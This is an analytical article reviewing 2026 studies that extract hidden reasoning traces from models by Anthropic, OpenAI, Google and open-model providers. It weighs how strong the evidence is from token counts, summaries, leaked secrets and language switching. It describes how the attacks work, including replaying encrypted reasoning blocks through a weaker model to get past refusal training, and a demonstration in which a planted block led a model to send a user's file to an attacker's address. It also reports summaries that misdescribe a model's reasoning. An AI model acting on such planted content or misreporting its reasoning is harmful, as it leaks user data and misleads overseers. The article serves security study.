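With 360 questions, the choice of questions alone creates a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, which is small enough to separate the three models on OpenThoughts. With 100 questions, the margin can be as wide as ten points, so DeepSeek's 71% on JEEBench and 64% on LiveCodeBench are not clearly different. As an example of the variation, Qwen's success rate was 30.8% on the full OpenThoughts test set but 24% on the 100 questions used for the deletion control.

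Qu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure variation between runs. Since the output is partly random, the same question might succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A rate of 66.4% could mean that about two thirds of the questions succeed every time and the rest never do, or that every question has a 66.4% chance of success on each attempt.

How much an outsider gains by trying again depends on whether the same questions succeed each time. If they do, three attempts per question would still recover 66.4% of the traces. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, three attempts would recover at least one near-verbatim copy for about 96% of the questions. For Qwen, the corresponding figures are 30.8% and about 67%. The true figures probably lie between these extremes, and a few repeated runs on the same questions would narrow the range considerably.

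Repeating the test would also show how much the results depend on the search for wording, which is itself partly random. Qu and colleagues argue that the agreement across models and collections supports their main findings despite the single run. This agreement is convincing evidence that near-verbatim extraction works on a substantial share of questions, but it is less convincing for the exact percentages. The researchers plan to release the data, code and tuned wording for the open models, which would let others repeat the test.

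## How much has been recovered from proprietary models?

The true traces of proprietary models are hidden, so three studies from August and September 2026 measure recovery mainly by comparing the length of the extracted text with the reported token count. In one study, nearly every text passes a strict version of this check, but in another, fewer than one in ten texts from one Claude model come within 10% of the reported length. Part of the difference between these results probably comes from how the researchers counted.

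### Replayed blocks from 17 models

In early July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues tested their replay method, in which a second model writes out an encrypted reasoning block, on six models from Anthropic, six from OpenAI and five from Google. The models ranged from small ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model attempted 120 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, for a total of about 2,040 traces.

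Both texts were counted with the source model's own tokenizer, so the ratio of extracted to reported length should be very close to 1 for a complete copy. The median ratio was 1.00 for each of the three providers, according to an online account of the work by Panfilov and colleagues. Depending on the provider, 82% to 89% of the traces were within 5% of the reported length. The extracted text was also about five times as long as the summary the provider showed, which is close to the factor of four that Zhang and colleagues found for GPT-5.4 mini.

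Between 11% and 18% of the traces therefore did not meet the 5% threshold. The published shares combine all of a provider's models, so one model could have done considerably worse than the rest without lowering its provider's figure by much. About individual models, the paper says only that the two counts track each other closely for most inputs on every model.

The experiment also limited generation to 12,000 tokens, and traces cluster at that limit in the published plots. The results therefore don't show how well the method works on longer traces, which are common on hard problems. With EchoCoT, near-verbatim recovery from DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell sharply for traces longer than 16,000 tokens.

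A smaller data set in an appendix suggests that the match was less reliable for mathematics. To compare summaries with traces, Panfilov and colleagues extracted reasoning on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, and kept only the traces whose length matched within 5%. That left 18 traces from Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol, one per problem. The 2025 AIME had 30 problems across two exams. If the researchers tried all of them with each model, only 60% of the Opus 4.8 traces and 50% of the GPT-5.6 Sol traces matched, well below the programming results. The sample is small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The paper doesn't discuss the difference.

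Recovering traces from OpenAI's models took more effort than from Anthropic's. A single fixed request worked for all the Claude traces in the comparison. For OpenAI's models, the researchers adapted their requests to individual blocks and kept the best of several samples, which may have improved the match in length.

The comparison doesn't include Claude Fable 5, so the result for Anthropic doesn't extend to that model. No other Claude model could use Fable 5's reasoning blocks, although blocks from every other Claude model the researchers tested were interchangeable.

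The researchers describe their results with varying confidence. The abstract of the paper says the method recovers traces verbatim, and the online account by Panfilov and colleagues says the text "can be treated as the original". In the body of the paper, Panfilov and colleagues write that they cannot guarantee an exact match, because they have no true traces and the model that writes out the text works partly at random. They also call the procedure "fuzzy" and say that its output may differ from the true reasoning. The cautious wording fits the measurements better, since a token count can't detect a wrong word. (The passwords and other secrets the same method recovered from public logs are a separate kind of evidence.)

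### Thousands of shorter traces

Panfilov and colleagues estimated that writing out 10,000 traces of 12,000 tokens each would cost about $720. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* then applied a variant of the method on a similar scale, though to much shorter traces. The researchers needed full traces as a baseline to test whether a student model learns as much from reasoning rebuilt from summaries.

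They extracted these from GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for each of the roughly 8,000 problems in a mathematics training set. They ran Sonnet 4.6 twice, once with a reasoning budget of 8,192 tokens and once at maximum effort.

| Model and setting | Median length reported by the provider | Share of traces that match in length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Not given | 99.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, budget of 8,192 tokens | 175 tokens | 99.9% |
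| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum effort | 430 tokens | 99.4% |

With about 8,000 questions, these shares mean about eight traces failed to match in each of the first two settings and about 50 in the third. The paper describes the matching traces as within 1% of the reported length, but its rule for Sonnet 4.6 is slightly looser, allowing a difference of 1% or three tokens, whichever is larger. Three tokens is 1.7% of a 175-token trace. The test is still demanding, because a trace missing one short sentence would usually fail.

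The test is much weaker for GPT-5 mini. OpenAI rounds that model's reported token counts to multiples of 64, and the researchers accepted any text within 64 tokens of the reported count. For a trace reported as 640 tokens, the recovered text could therefore be 10% too long or too short and still match. The tolerance falls to 1% only at 6,400 tokens.

The rounding also matters for the July results, because Panfilov and colleagues assumed that providers report exact token counts for billing. If OpenAI was already rounding in July, the effect would be small on a trace of several thousand tokens, but on a trace of 600 tokens, a difference of 64 tokens is about twice the 5% tolerance.

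The high match rates come from easy material. A 175-token trace is about one paragraph, so the model writing it out has little opportunity to lose its place or start summarizing. The questions were also simple enough to train a student model with 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The results show that the method can be extremely consistent on short mathematical traces, but not that it would match 99% of long ones.

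The description of the extraction doesn't give the number of attempts per trace. If the researchers repeated failed extractions until the length matched, 99.9% is the share they could eventually recover, and a single attempt would succeed less often.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* does not date its extraction, which most likely took place in August or September 2026. The researchers excluded Gemini because Google had already closed the route when they ran their experiments, so they must have worked after the July tests by Panfilov and colleagues. They also describe OpenAI's rounding as it stood in September. Panfilov and colleagues report that their own results were no longer reproducible as of August, after the providers had made changes, but the later extraction reached the Claude and OpenAI models through another company's cloud service, which was still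 open to the method when the paper was written.

The two papers are consistent if the earlier one describes the providers' own interfaces and the cloud service had not yet received the same fix. The researchers notified Anthropic, OpenAI and the cloud company before submitting the paper.

Alexander Panfilov, the first author of the earlier study, also co-wrote this one, so it was not an independent replication. The researchers have published their other code but not the extraction code, so other groups can't easily check the result. They say the length check is meant to ensure that the extracted reasoning "likely matches" the original, but they don't claim to have verified the wording. The limitations they list concern the training experiments, such as the small student models and the exclusive use of mathematics.

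### Five Gemini and Claude models during tool use

Qu and colleagues also ran EchoCoT, their tool-use method, on five proprietary models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The three Gemini models are from Google's faster, cheaper lines, so the results may not carry over to its larger Pro models.

Each model received 400 questions, 100 from each of the four collections used for the open models. The researchers set reasoning effort to medium and ran each question once. As with the open models, an automatic search tuned the requests for each target beforehand.

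The length columns in the table below show shares of all 400 questions. The small remainder is attempts in which the model never called the tool. The last two columns cover only texts that came within 30% of the reported length and had a usable summary for comparison.

| Model | Within 10% of reported length | 10–30% off | More than 30% off | Texts scored on content | Mean Entailment Score | Mean Summary Token Recall |
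|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 22.0% | 40.8% | 205 | 0.954 | 0.605 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 32.0% | 29.8% | 38.3% | 247 | 0.929 | 0.435 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.3% | 10.8% | 67.5% | 119 | 0.850 | 0.479 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 68.5% | 17.0% | 312 | 0.987 | 0.828 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.0% | 65.8% | 16.5% | 95 | 0.994 | 0.836 |

On the open models, about 71% of texts were within 10% of the right length for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 48% for GLM-5.2 and 35% for Qwen3.5-Plus. The shares for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are close to that of Qwen, the most resistant of the three open models, and those for the other proprietary models are well below it. The comparison is rough because the proprietary figures mix counts from two tokenizers.

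Gemini 3.5 Flash leaked the least by this measure. Two thirds of its texts differed from the reported length by more than 30%, and a typical text had 723 tokens where Google reported 1,474. Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were very uneven. More than a third of its texts came within 10% of the reported length, but a typical text was about half as long as reported (1,849 tokens against 3,744).

Some individual texts were very long. One from Gemini 3.5 Flash had 17,645 tokens, compared with a reported 18,119. With high reasoning effort and a larger output limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 33,463 tokens, less than 2% more than the reported 32,948. At medium effort, however, the longest text from Gemini 2.5 Flash had 23,429 tokens, 26% more than the reported 18,568. At least some of that text presumably came from outside the hidden trace, unless the difference in tokenizers is unusually large.

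#### What the comparison with summaries adds

The Entailment Scores are high for all five models. Among the scored texts, the extracted text supported between 85% and 99% of the claims in an average summary. For two models, though, the scores leave out most of the 400 questions. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, this is mainly because so many extracted texts were far from the reported length. For Opus 4.6, more than 80% of the texts came within 30% of the reported length, but Anthropic returned a summary for only 31.5% of the questions.

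The two companies' models differ much more on Summary Token Recall. The extracted Claude texts contained about 83% of the words in their summaries, compared with 44% to 61% for the Gemini texts. For the open models, Qu and colleagues could measure both Summary Token Recall and the extracted text's overlap with the true trace (Token F1). They fitted a straight line to these two measures and used it to estimate Token F1 for the proprietary models.

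By that estimate, 84.0% of the scored Sonnet 4.6 texts would have a Token F1 above 0.8, and 32.4% would be above 0.9. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, only 0.4% would exceed 0.8 and none would exceed 0.9. Even 0.8 is well short of near-verbatim recovery. The invented paraphrase that illustrated the scores earlier scored 0.8 with only 20% of the trace in unbroken matching runs.

The estimates are also rough. Across 1,024 examples from the open models, the rank correlation between Summary Token Recall and Token F1 was 0.532, where 1 would mean the two measures always ranked the texts in the same order. The correlation was generally stronger for texts of about the right length, which is a good reason to exclude texts that were much too long or too short.

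Some of the gap between Claude and Gemini may come from differences in how the providers write summaries. One model with one set of instructions wrote all the summaries for the open models, but commercial summaries vary more. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* describes Claude's summaries as the most concise of the three providers' and Gemini's as full of personified expressions. If the trace itself didn't use such expressions, they would lower recall even for a perfect copy. That would fit the results for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose extracted texts supported 93% of the summaries' claims but contained only 44% of their words.

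The extracted texts also include material that the summaries leave out. In one example from Sonnet 4.6, the summary includes only a statement that the model is ready to implement its solution, while the extracted text contains detailed Python code. The extracted text had 4,896 tokens, against a reported 5,505. The code shows that the model did more than expand the summary's wording, but a model that has just solved a programming problem could also write such code from scratch.

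The table includes no OpenAI models. Qu and colleagues mention one, o4-mini, but only for leaking text that matched a publicly reported system prompt (the standing instructions a provider gives a model before the user's request). They report no length or content scores for its reasoning, so their study does not estimate how well EchoCoT recovers traces from OpenAI's models.

Qu and colleagues claim "potentially high-fidelity" extraction from the five proprietary models, which is weaker than the near-verbatim recovery they report for open ones. They say their scores are only proxy estimates because they lack the true traces and the providers' tokenizers. They are not publicly releasing the requests tuned for proprietary models but will share them with researchers on reasonable request, so an independent check is possible.

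### Why the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 differ

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the only model that appears in all three studies.

| Study | Questions | Length of hidden traces | Match with reported length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panfilov and colleagues | 120 programming problems | Up to about 12,000 tokens | 82–89% within 5%, by provider; no separate figure for Sonnet 4.6 |
| *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* | About 8,000 mathematics problems | Median of 175 or 430 tokens, depending on effort | 99.9% or 99.4% within 1% or three tokens |
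| Qu and colleagues | 400 problems in mathematics, science, programming and other subjects | Typically about 1,750 tokens | 9.5% within 10%; a further 68.5% within 30% |

The low figure in the last row may be due more to differences between tokenizers than to missing text. The typical Sonnet text that Qu and colleagues extracted had 1,403 tokens when counted with a public tokenizer, 80% of the 1,747 that Anthropic reported, and the proportion for Opus 4.6 was almost the same. If Anthropic's tokenizer splits ordinary reasoning into about a quarter more tokens than the public one, a perfect copy would appear 20% too short. Most good copies would then fall in the 10–30% band, where about two thirds of the Claude texts are.

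The other two studies avoided this problem by using the provider's tokenizer for both counts, and neither found a general shortfall for Claude. But a difference between tokenizers probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because the longest Sonnet text was 16% short and the Python example only 11%, although the effect of the tokenizers could also vary with the mix of code, symbols and prose. The models may have left out some of their reasoning, as the open models often did. Qu and colleagues could check this by sending their saved texts back to the same Claude models and using Anthropic's count, as Panfilov and colleagues did.

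The methods also differ in which model has to reveal the reasoning. EchoCoT needs the target model to do so, and Panfilov and colleagues say that providers train their strongest models to refuse. Replaying a block avoids that training by using a weaker model. The two methods could therefore recover different amounts of reasoning, but the published lengths aren't enough to separate such a difference from the effect of the tokenizers.

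## What do token counts and summaries prove when the true trace is hidden?

A text whose length differs from the hidden trace's can't be a complete copy, but a matching length doesn't prove that any of the text was copied. A match is stronger evidence when texts that aren't copies rarely match, and researchers can measure how often they do only on models with readable traces.

### How often a matching length meant a copy

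The best figures come from Qu and colleagues, who put 660 questions to each of three open models. The table compares the texts that passed at level 90 with those of about the right length but with different wording. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.5-Plus | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-verbatim | 454 | 179 | 291 |
| About the right length, different wording | 16 | 51 | 27 |
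| Near-verbatim share of texts of about the right length | 97% | 78% | 92% |
| Share of failed attempts with about the right length | 7.8% | 10.6% | 7.3% |

"About the right length" almost certainly means within 10%. Qu and colleagues don't give a cutoff for this group, but they were sorting attempts that had failed at level 90, where the limit is 10%. They also describe the texts that were too short or too long as failing the length requirement. If they used a wider band, the shares in the third row are slightly too low.

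Those shares probably don't carry over to proprietary models, partly because failed attempts can match the true trace's length by accident, as 7% to 11% of them did in the last row. When most attempts succeed, these accidental matches hardly matter, but when few succeed, they can outnumber the copies. Suppose every copy and a tenth of failures match in length. If 600 of 1,000 attempts are copies, 640 texts match and 94% of them are copies. If only 50 are copies, 145 texts match and 34% of them are copies.

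For Gemini 3.5 Flash, 19.3% of texts came within 10% of the reported length. If its failures matched the length this closely as often as those of the open models, about half to two thirds of those texts would be near-verbatim. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 36.5% matched, the same calculation gives 79% to 86%. These estimates are only illustrations, because the rate of accidental matches is not known for any proprietary model.

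That rate could well be higher than for the open models, which mostly failed by leaving out reasoning, which a token count can detect. A model trained to keep its reasoning private might instead write a presentable substitute, which could be any length. During a failed attempt on OpenAI's o4-mini, Qu and colleagues obtained an unverified fragment in which an objection to revealing the reasoning is followed by "Let's just put the math".

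The average Length Error is even weaker evidence of recovery. On the OpenThoughts questions, Qwen3.5-Plus had almost the same average with EchoCoT (0.640) as with a plain request to repeat its reasoning (0.647), although only EchoCoT recovered any near-verbatim texts. For GLM-5.2, the plain request had a lower, and therefore better, average than EchoCoT (0.784 against 1.040).

### Problems with the token count

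The estimate from the open models also assumes that both lengths were measured with the same tokenizer. That may be wrong for the two Claude models, whose extracted texts were typically about 0.8 times the reported length.

If the tokenizers do differ, the mismatch can make good copies look too short and padded copies look accurate. Suppose Anthropic counts 1,000 tokens in a trace and the public tokenizer counts 800. A perfect copy then has a Length Error of 0.20, while a copy with 200 tokens of padding has a Length Error of 0. At that ratio, the 9.5% of Sonnet 4.6 texts within 10% of the reported length would be 12.5% to 37.5% too long, and many of the best copies would be in the next band.

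Counting both texts with the provider's tokenizer, as Panfilov and colleagues did, removes this problem but not the effect of rounding. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* allowed a 64-token difference for GPT-5 mini, which is as strict as a 5% limit only for traces of at least 1,280 tokens. The whole hidden trace in the pens example is about 64 tokens long, so the recovered copy of a longer trace could omit an abandoned attempt of that length and still pass.

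Another problem is that Qu and colleagues used length both to produce the texts and to grade them. They chose among the candidates by length, and they tuned their requests with a search that first maximized the share of texts within 10% of the target length. A good length score is partly a result of this selection and tuning.

Choosing by length does seem to help an attacker find better copies, though. In one test on the open models, Qu and colleagues withheld all length information and went back to their hand-written requests. The average success rate at level 90 was 15.0% when they took the last candidate and 12.0% when they took the longest. In the main experiment, the same requests averaged 19.5% when candidates were chosen by length. The comparison is rough because the first test used 100 questions per model and the main experiment used 360.

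A matching token count is weaker evidence of success when it was also used to choose the candidate trace. Reporting the lengths of all the candidates, or always scoring the last one, would show how much of the match comes from that choice.

### Problems with the summary

Two examples published by Qu and colleagues show how misleading Summary Token Recall can be. In the Sonnet 4.6 example, the summary and the extracted text open with several sentences that match almost word for word, and the recall is 0.805. In the Gemini 3.5 Flash example, the summary is a polished essay about the model's thought process and shares little phrasing with the extracted text, yet the recall is higher, at 0.864. This is probably because the extracted text is 17,645 tokens long, enough to contain most of the summary's vocabulary.

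The shared passage is better evidence than either score. Qu and colleagues used summaries only for scoring, so Sonnet 4.6 apparently had no summary to copy from. The two texts share arbitrary variable names, such as "i_val" and "b_max", which a new solution would be unlikely to repeat. The hidden trace is the obvious common source. This is one hand-picked example, and its opening mostly restates the question, which any new solution might also do. But the same comparison would work on every text with a summary, and counting long exact matches would be more convincing than counting shared words.

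#### Summaries that misdescribe the trace

A summary may also give a false picture of the reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues found what they call a considerable number of unfaithful summaries. In one case, the summary describes Claude Opus 4.8 working steadily through a 2025 AIME geometry problem with the law of cosines. In the extracted text, the model begins by recognising the problem and giving the correct answer, 60, before attempting a solution.

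This finding assumes that the extracted text is genuine. If the text and the summary disagree, either could be wrong. In this case the text contains most of the geometry in the summary, so a trace invented from the summary might score as well as the real one.

A reconstructed trace can agree with its summary without being authentic. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* used a small model to expand summaries and answers into full-length reasoning, which naturally agrees with the summaries it was made from. After further training, student models that had learned from these reconstructions performed about as well as those that had learned from full traces, so a trace's usefulness for training doesn't show that it is authentic either.

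#### How well the summary score was calibrated

The rank correlation of 0.532 between Summary Token Recall and Token F1 comes from 1,024 examples that Qu and colleagues gathered while searching for effective requests on the three open models.

A correlation of that size is useful for comparing large groups of texts but weak for judging a single one. It also pools three models. If the model that produced better copies also had summaries closer to its own wording, part of the correlation would come from differences between models, and the score would be less useful within any single model.

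For the 332 texts within 30% of the right length, Qu and colleagues fitted a line, which comes to roughly:

> Estimated Token F1 = 0.15 + 0.88 × Summary Token Recall

The ordinary correlation here was 0.577, so the line explains about a third of the variation in Token F1 (0.577 squared is 0.33). Applying the line to each proprietary model's average recall gives an estimated Token F1 of 0.88 for Sonnet 4.6, 0.89 for Opus 4.6 and 0.53 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Zhang and colleagues achieved about the same score as the Gemini estimate against DeepSeek-R1's true traces by reconstruction alone, although the two studies used different models and questions.

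The main weakness of this calibration is that GPT-4.1 mini wrote all the summaries, whereas Anthropic and Google use their own summarisers. If a provider's summaries stay closer to the trace's wording than GPT-4.1 mini's did, the line overestimates how closely the copy matches the trace. If they paraphrase more, the line underestimates the match. The opening of the Sonnet 4.6 example suggests that Claude summaries sometimes repeat the trace's wording closely, so the estimates for Claude may be too high.

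Even a perfect calibration would only estimate Token F1, which can't show that a text is near-verbatim.

In the test without length information, Qu and colleagues also tried choosing the candidate with the highest summary recall. The average success rate was 13.7%, compared with 15.0% for taking the last candidate. The difference is too small to mean much, but recall clearly didn't help identify the best copy, even though GPT-4.1 mini had written those summaries too.

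### Length and summaries give different rankings

Token counts and summaries rank the five proprietary models that Qu and colleagues tested in substantially different orders of leakage. This suggests that at least one of these measures doesn't capture the quality of a copy well.

| Model | Within 10% of reported length | Within 30% of reported length | Mean Summary Token Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
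| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% (1st) | 58.5% (4th) | 0.605 (3rd) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 32.0% (2nd) | 61.8% (3rd) | 0.435 (5th) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.3% (3rd) | 30.1% (5th) | 0.479 (4th) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.0% (4th) | 82.8% (1st) | 0.836 (1st) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% (5th) | 78.0% (2nd) | 0.828 (2nd) |

All three Gemini models leaked more than either Claude model under the strict 10% length limit, but less than either by summary recall. Widening the length limit to 30% also moves the Claude models from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

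The tokenizers could explain why Claude does badly at 10% and well at 30%, and the summarisers could explain its high recall. Tuning is a less likely explanation for the recall, because Qu and colleagues tuned their requests for Opus 4.6 on length alone and it still had the highest recall of the five.

These results are therefore a poor basis for judging which provider protected its reasoning better. They do rule out complete copies in many cases. Two thirds of the Gemini 3.5 Flash texts differed from the reported length by more than 30%, which is probably too much for tokenizer differences to explain.

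### Private data in public session logs

Some content is much harder to produce without access to the trace. A key made of 20 random letters and digits has about 7 × 10³⁵ possible values, so a model that writes out the right one must have copied it from a source. The passwords and keys that Panfilov and colleagues recovered from public logs are therefore better evidence than any match in length.

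The researchers collected 6,708 sessions of Claude, GPT and Gemini models working as agents, which other people had published on GitHub and Hugging Face. Their replay method produced 315,320 texts from the encrypted reasoning blocks in those logs. This total counts every output, whether or not it matches the original reasoning. A language model then searched the texts for private information and flagged 1,028 (0.3%), which came from 328 sessions (4.9%).

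Some sessions were benchmark runs with invented people. The genuine sessions yielded 704 private items, including 62 API keys (credentials programs use to access a service), 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 30 personal email addresses. All but 64 of the 704 items also appeared in the visible part of the session.

#### Did the decoding model see the chat?

The 640 matching items prove something about the block only if the model that wrote out the reasoning could not also read the visible chat. If it could, it might have copied a password from the chat.

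The paper's main text describes sending the decoding model only the encrypted block, and it says that all the evaluations, including the one on public logs, used the same basic procedure. If so, the matching items strongly confirm that the method reads hidden traces. A random key that appears in both the extracted text and the chat must have been in the block, because the decoding model had no other source for it.

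This evidence is stronger for some items than others, because a model could guess a common first name or a plausible postal address, but not a random key. Finding the key confirms only that part of the text, since the model might copy it exactly and summarise the paragraph around it. The items therefore can't show how much of each trace was recovered.

One of the benchmark examples allows a similar check against a public document. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was booking a flight for an invented traveller, and the extracted reasoning contains the traveller's personal details. Anyone can compare these with the details in the benchmark's public file. The decoding model came out in 2025 and the benchmark in 2026, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them.

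#### The 64 items missing from the chat

The items that don't appear in the visible chat are the most alarming for users, but they are weaker evidence that the method works. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the model may have brought the information in from its memory of earlier sessions, or that the user may have deleted it from the visible text before publishing the log but couldn't delete it from the encrypted block. The second explanation fits what they often saw: when a user asked an agent to remove private data, the agent listed that data in its reasoning.

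There are also more mundane explanations. The original model may have made up an example password, or the decoding model may have invented one. The model that labelled the items may have labelled a placeholder as a real value. If the comparison required exact matches, a single wrong character would make a key that was in the chat seem to be missing.

The published log isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities. The account's owner or the service that issued the key could tell, but Panfilov and colleagues deleted the recovered secrets after classifying and counting them. This was the right way to treat strangers' passwords, but it means the 64 items will probably stay unconfirmed.

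### Tests that would settle more

The matching keys work as a test because they are random and the decoding model had no other way to learn them. Researchers could create the same conditions by planting random strings in a task so that the original model repeats them in its reasoning but not in its answer.

In one demonstration, Panfilov and colleagues planted an instruction containing a made-up web address in one model's reasoning, then replayed the encrypted reasoning block to another model during an unrelated task. The second model wrote a program that sent the user's file to that address. This shows that a block can carry specific content from one model to another, but it doesn't show that a model can write out the block in full.

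Measuring completeness would require spreading the strings through a long trace. If an extracted text contained 18 of 20 planted strings in the right order, the estimated coverage would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. More strings would narrow the interval. A model might copy strange strings more accurately than ordinary reasoning, so the estimate could still be somewhat too high.

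Planting strings in the question wouldn't work for EchoCoT, because the model that writes out the reasoning has also seen the question. The random element would have to originate in the hidden trace. In another example from Panfilov and colleagues, GPT-5 chose an obscure chemistry topic and reasoned about it in its hidden trace, then answered with a single word. The extracted text names a specific reaction that neither the question nor the answer mentions. That alone doesn't prove the text came from the hidden trace, since a model inventing a trace would also have to pick some reaction.

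Repeating the extraction would help. If several attempts on the same stored block named the same reaction, while fresh runs of the question usually chose different ones, the choice must have come from the block. The fresh runs are needed because models choose some reactions more often than others, so two independent choices may agree more often than random picks would.

The same approach works for whole traces. If two extractions each get 1% of the tokens wrong, independently, they should agree on about 98% of the text. Two newly written solutions would agree far less, like the independent traces Luo and colleagues compared. High agreement would be good evidence of a common source, but it would not reveal mistakes that both extractions make, such as dropping the same long calculation or tidying the notation in the same way. Using two different decoding models would make shared mistakes less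 likely.

Qu and colleagues have up to three candidates for each question, but those aren't independent. The model wrote the second and third with its earlier versions still in context, so it could have copied from them. A fair comparison needs separate attempts that start from the same trace.

The control that Lu and colleagues use for traces would also work for summaries. Researchers could score each summary against the text from its own run and against a text from another run of the same question. They would need nothing from the provider except the summaries it already returns.

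The provider could check most directly whether an extracted text matches the hidden trace, since it can read that trace. Given the text and the matching request, it could compute Token-EM and Length Error and report only those two numbers, without exposing any reasoning. Ideally, an outside auditor would run the comparison, because the provider has a commercial interest in reporting a poor match.

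## Is language switching a sign of a real trace?

Some of the texts that Qu and colleagues extracted from Gemini models change language partway through. In one case, Gemini 3.5 Flash was given an English question about how fast a zinc electrode corrodes in contact with a copper one. The extracted text includes a simulated Google search for the question and speculation that it might be homework from a Chinese university. It then restates the question in Chinese and tries to identify which chapter of a Chinese physical chemistry textbook it came from. Texts from Gemini 2.5 Flash switch to Chinese, Japanese and Russian.

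The researchers call language switching a sign of hidden-trace extraction. It could be useful evidence, since it doesn't depend on token counts or summaries. But they found the switches by reading the texts, and they don't report how often switches occur. A switch's value as evidence depends on how often switches appear in real traces and in made-up reasoning.

### Why reasoning models mix languages

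DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by rewarding correct answers and the right layout, with no reward for readable reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model sometimes combined English and Chinese in a single trace. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a language-consistency reward:

> Language reward = (words in the target language) / (all words in the trace)

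A 1,000-word English trace with 30 Chinese words in it would score 0.97. The reward made traces easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance. It didn't fully stop language mixing, which the later journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), still lists as a limitation. The paper suggests that the mixing may come from the underlying model, which mainly uses Chinese and English.

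In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) measured how often models switch between Chinese and English while reasoning. They gave several open models the MATH500 problems in both languages and counted the problems on which each model switched. They asked the ordinary models, which don't reason at length by default, to write out long reasoning too.

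| Model | Type | Switched on Chinese questions | Switched on English questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Ordinary | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reasoning | 77.4% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reasoning | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 27.1% | 0.0% |

Li and colleagues attribute the higher rates in reasoning models to training that rewards only the outcome. In a small model they followed through such training, switching became more common, and responses that mixed languages were more often correct. Mixing can also help a model after training. When they forced QwQ-32B-Preview to stay in Chinese, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on the Chinese version of MATH500 but rose on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam.

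The last column of the table matters most for the Gemini example, because that question was in English. Switching was very rare on English questions in every model. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, found the same tendency in a larger collection of about 7,000 traces from 15 models in 18 languages. They left English prompts out of their main measurements because those prompts so seldom led to switching.

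OpenAI's o1 appeared to be an exception. In January 2025, TechSpot reported that users had seen the model switch to Chinese, Persian and other languages while working on English questions. Outside experts suggested several causes, including Chinese companies that label training data and the possibility that some languages suit some problems better. OpenAI gave no immediate explanation when asked, according to Gizmodo's *Why Does ChatGPT’s Algorithm ‘Think’ in Chinese?*

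However, those users were reading a summary of o1's reasoning, not the raw trace. Willison explained in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that a separate mechanism produced the summary shown in o1's interface. The Chinese may have come from either the trace or the summarising step.

### How much a switch can prove

The strength of this kind of evidence is a likelihood ratio:

> Likelihood ratio = (share of real traces that switch) / (share of fabricated traces that switch)

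A fabricated trace here means text a model makes up to look like reasoning, including a reconstructed trace. Multiplying the odds that a text is real by this ratio gives the odds after seeing a language switch. The table below starts from even odds, a 50% chance that the text is real, and all of its rates are invented for illustration.

| Real traces that switch | Fabricated traces that switch | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a text with a switch is real |
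|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 20 | 95% |
| 2% | 1% | 2 | 67% |
| 2% | 2% | 1 | 50% |
| 2% | 4% | 0.5 | 33% |

The share of real traces that switch languages is the same in every row, but depending on the row, a switch is strong evidence for a real trace, no evidence either way, or evidence against one. Knowing that real traces sometimes switch is therefore not enough to tell whether a switch is a sign of a real trace.

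No published study appears to give either rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3.5 Flash. Li and colleagues' figures allow a very rough estimate, if we treat the long reasoning that an ordinary model writes on request as a substitute for fabricated reasoning. On Chinese questions, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B switched languages about three times as often as the ordinary models from the same families, and QwQ-32B-Preview switched about nine times as often. On that basis, a switch would be moderately good evidence that a trace is real.

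On English questions, the comparison is inconclusive. The two QwQ models switched slightly more often than the ordinary Qwen model, but DeepSeek-R1 switched less often than DeepSeek-V3. The highest rates in that column amount to only two or three problems in 500, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The sampling settings also matter. DeepSeek-R1-Zero switched less than DeepSeek-R1 in this test, although DeepSeek had described language mixing as a particular problem of R1-Zero. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because they always took the model's most probable next token. Qu and colleagues ran Gemini with more randomness.

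A few examples found by hand are weak evidence about the ratio, because a large set of texts will contain some rare events. If only one in 200 fabricated texts switched language, a set the size of the one from the two Gemini models (about 800 texts) would still contain about four examples.

### Other explanations for the Chinese passage

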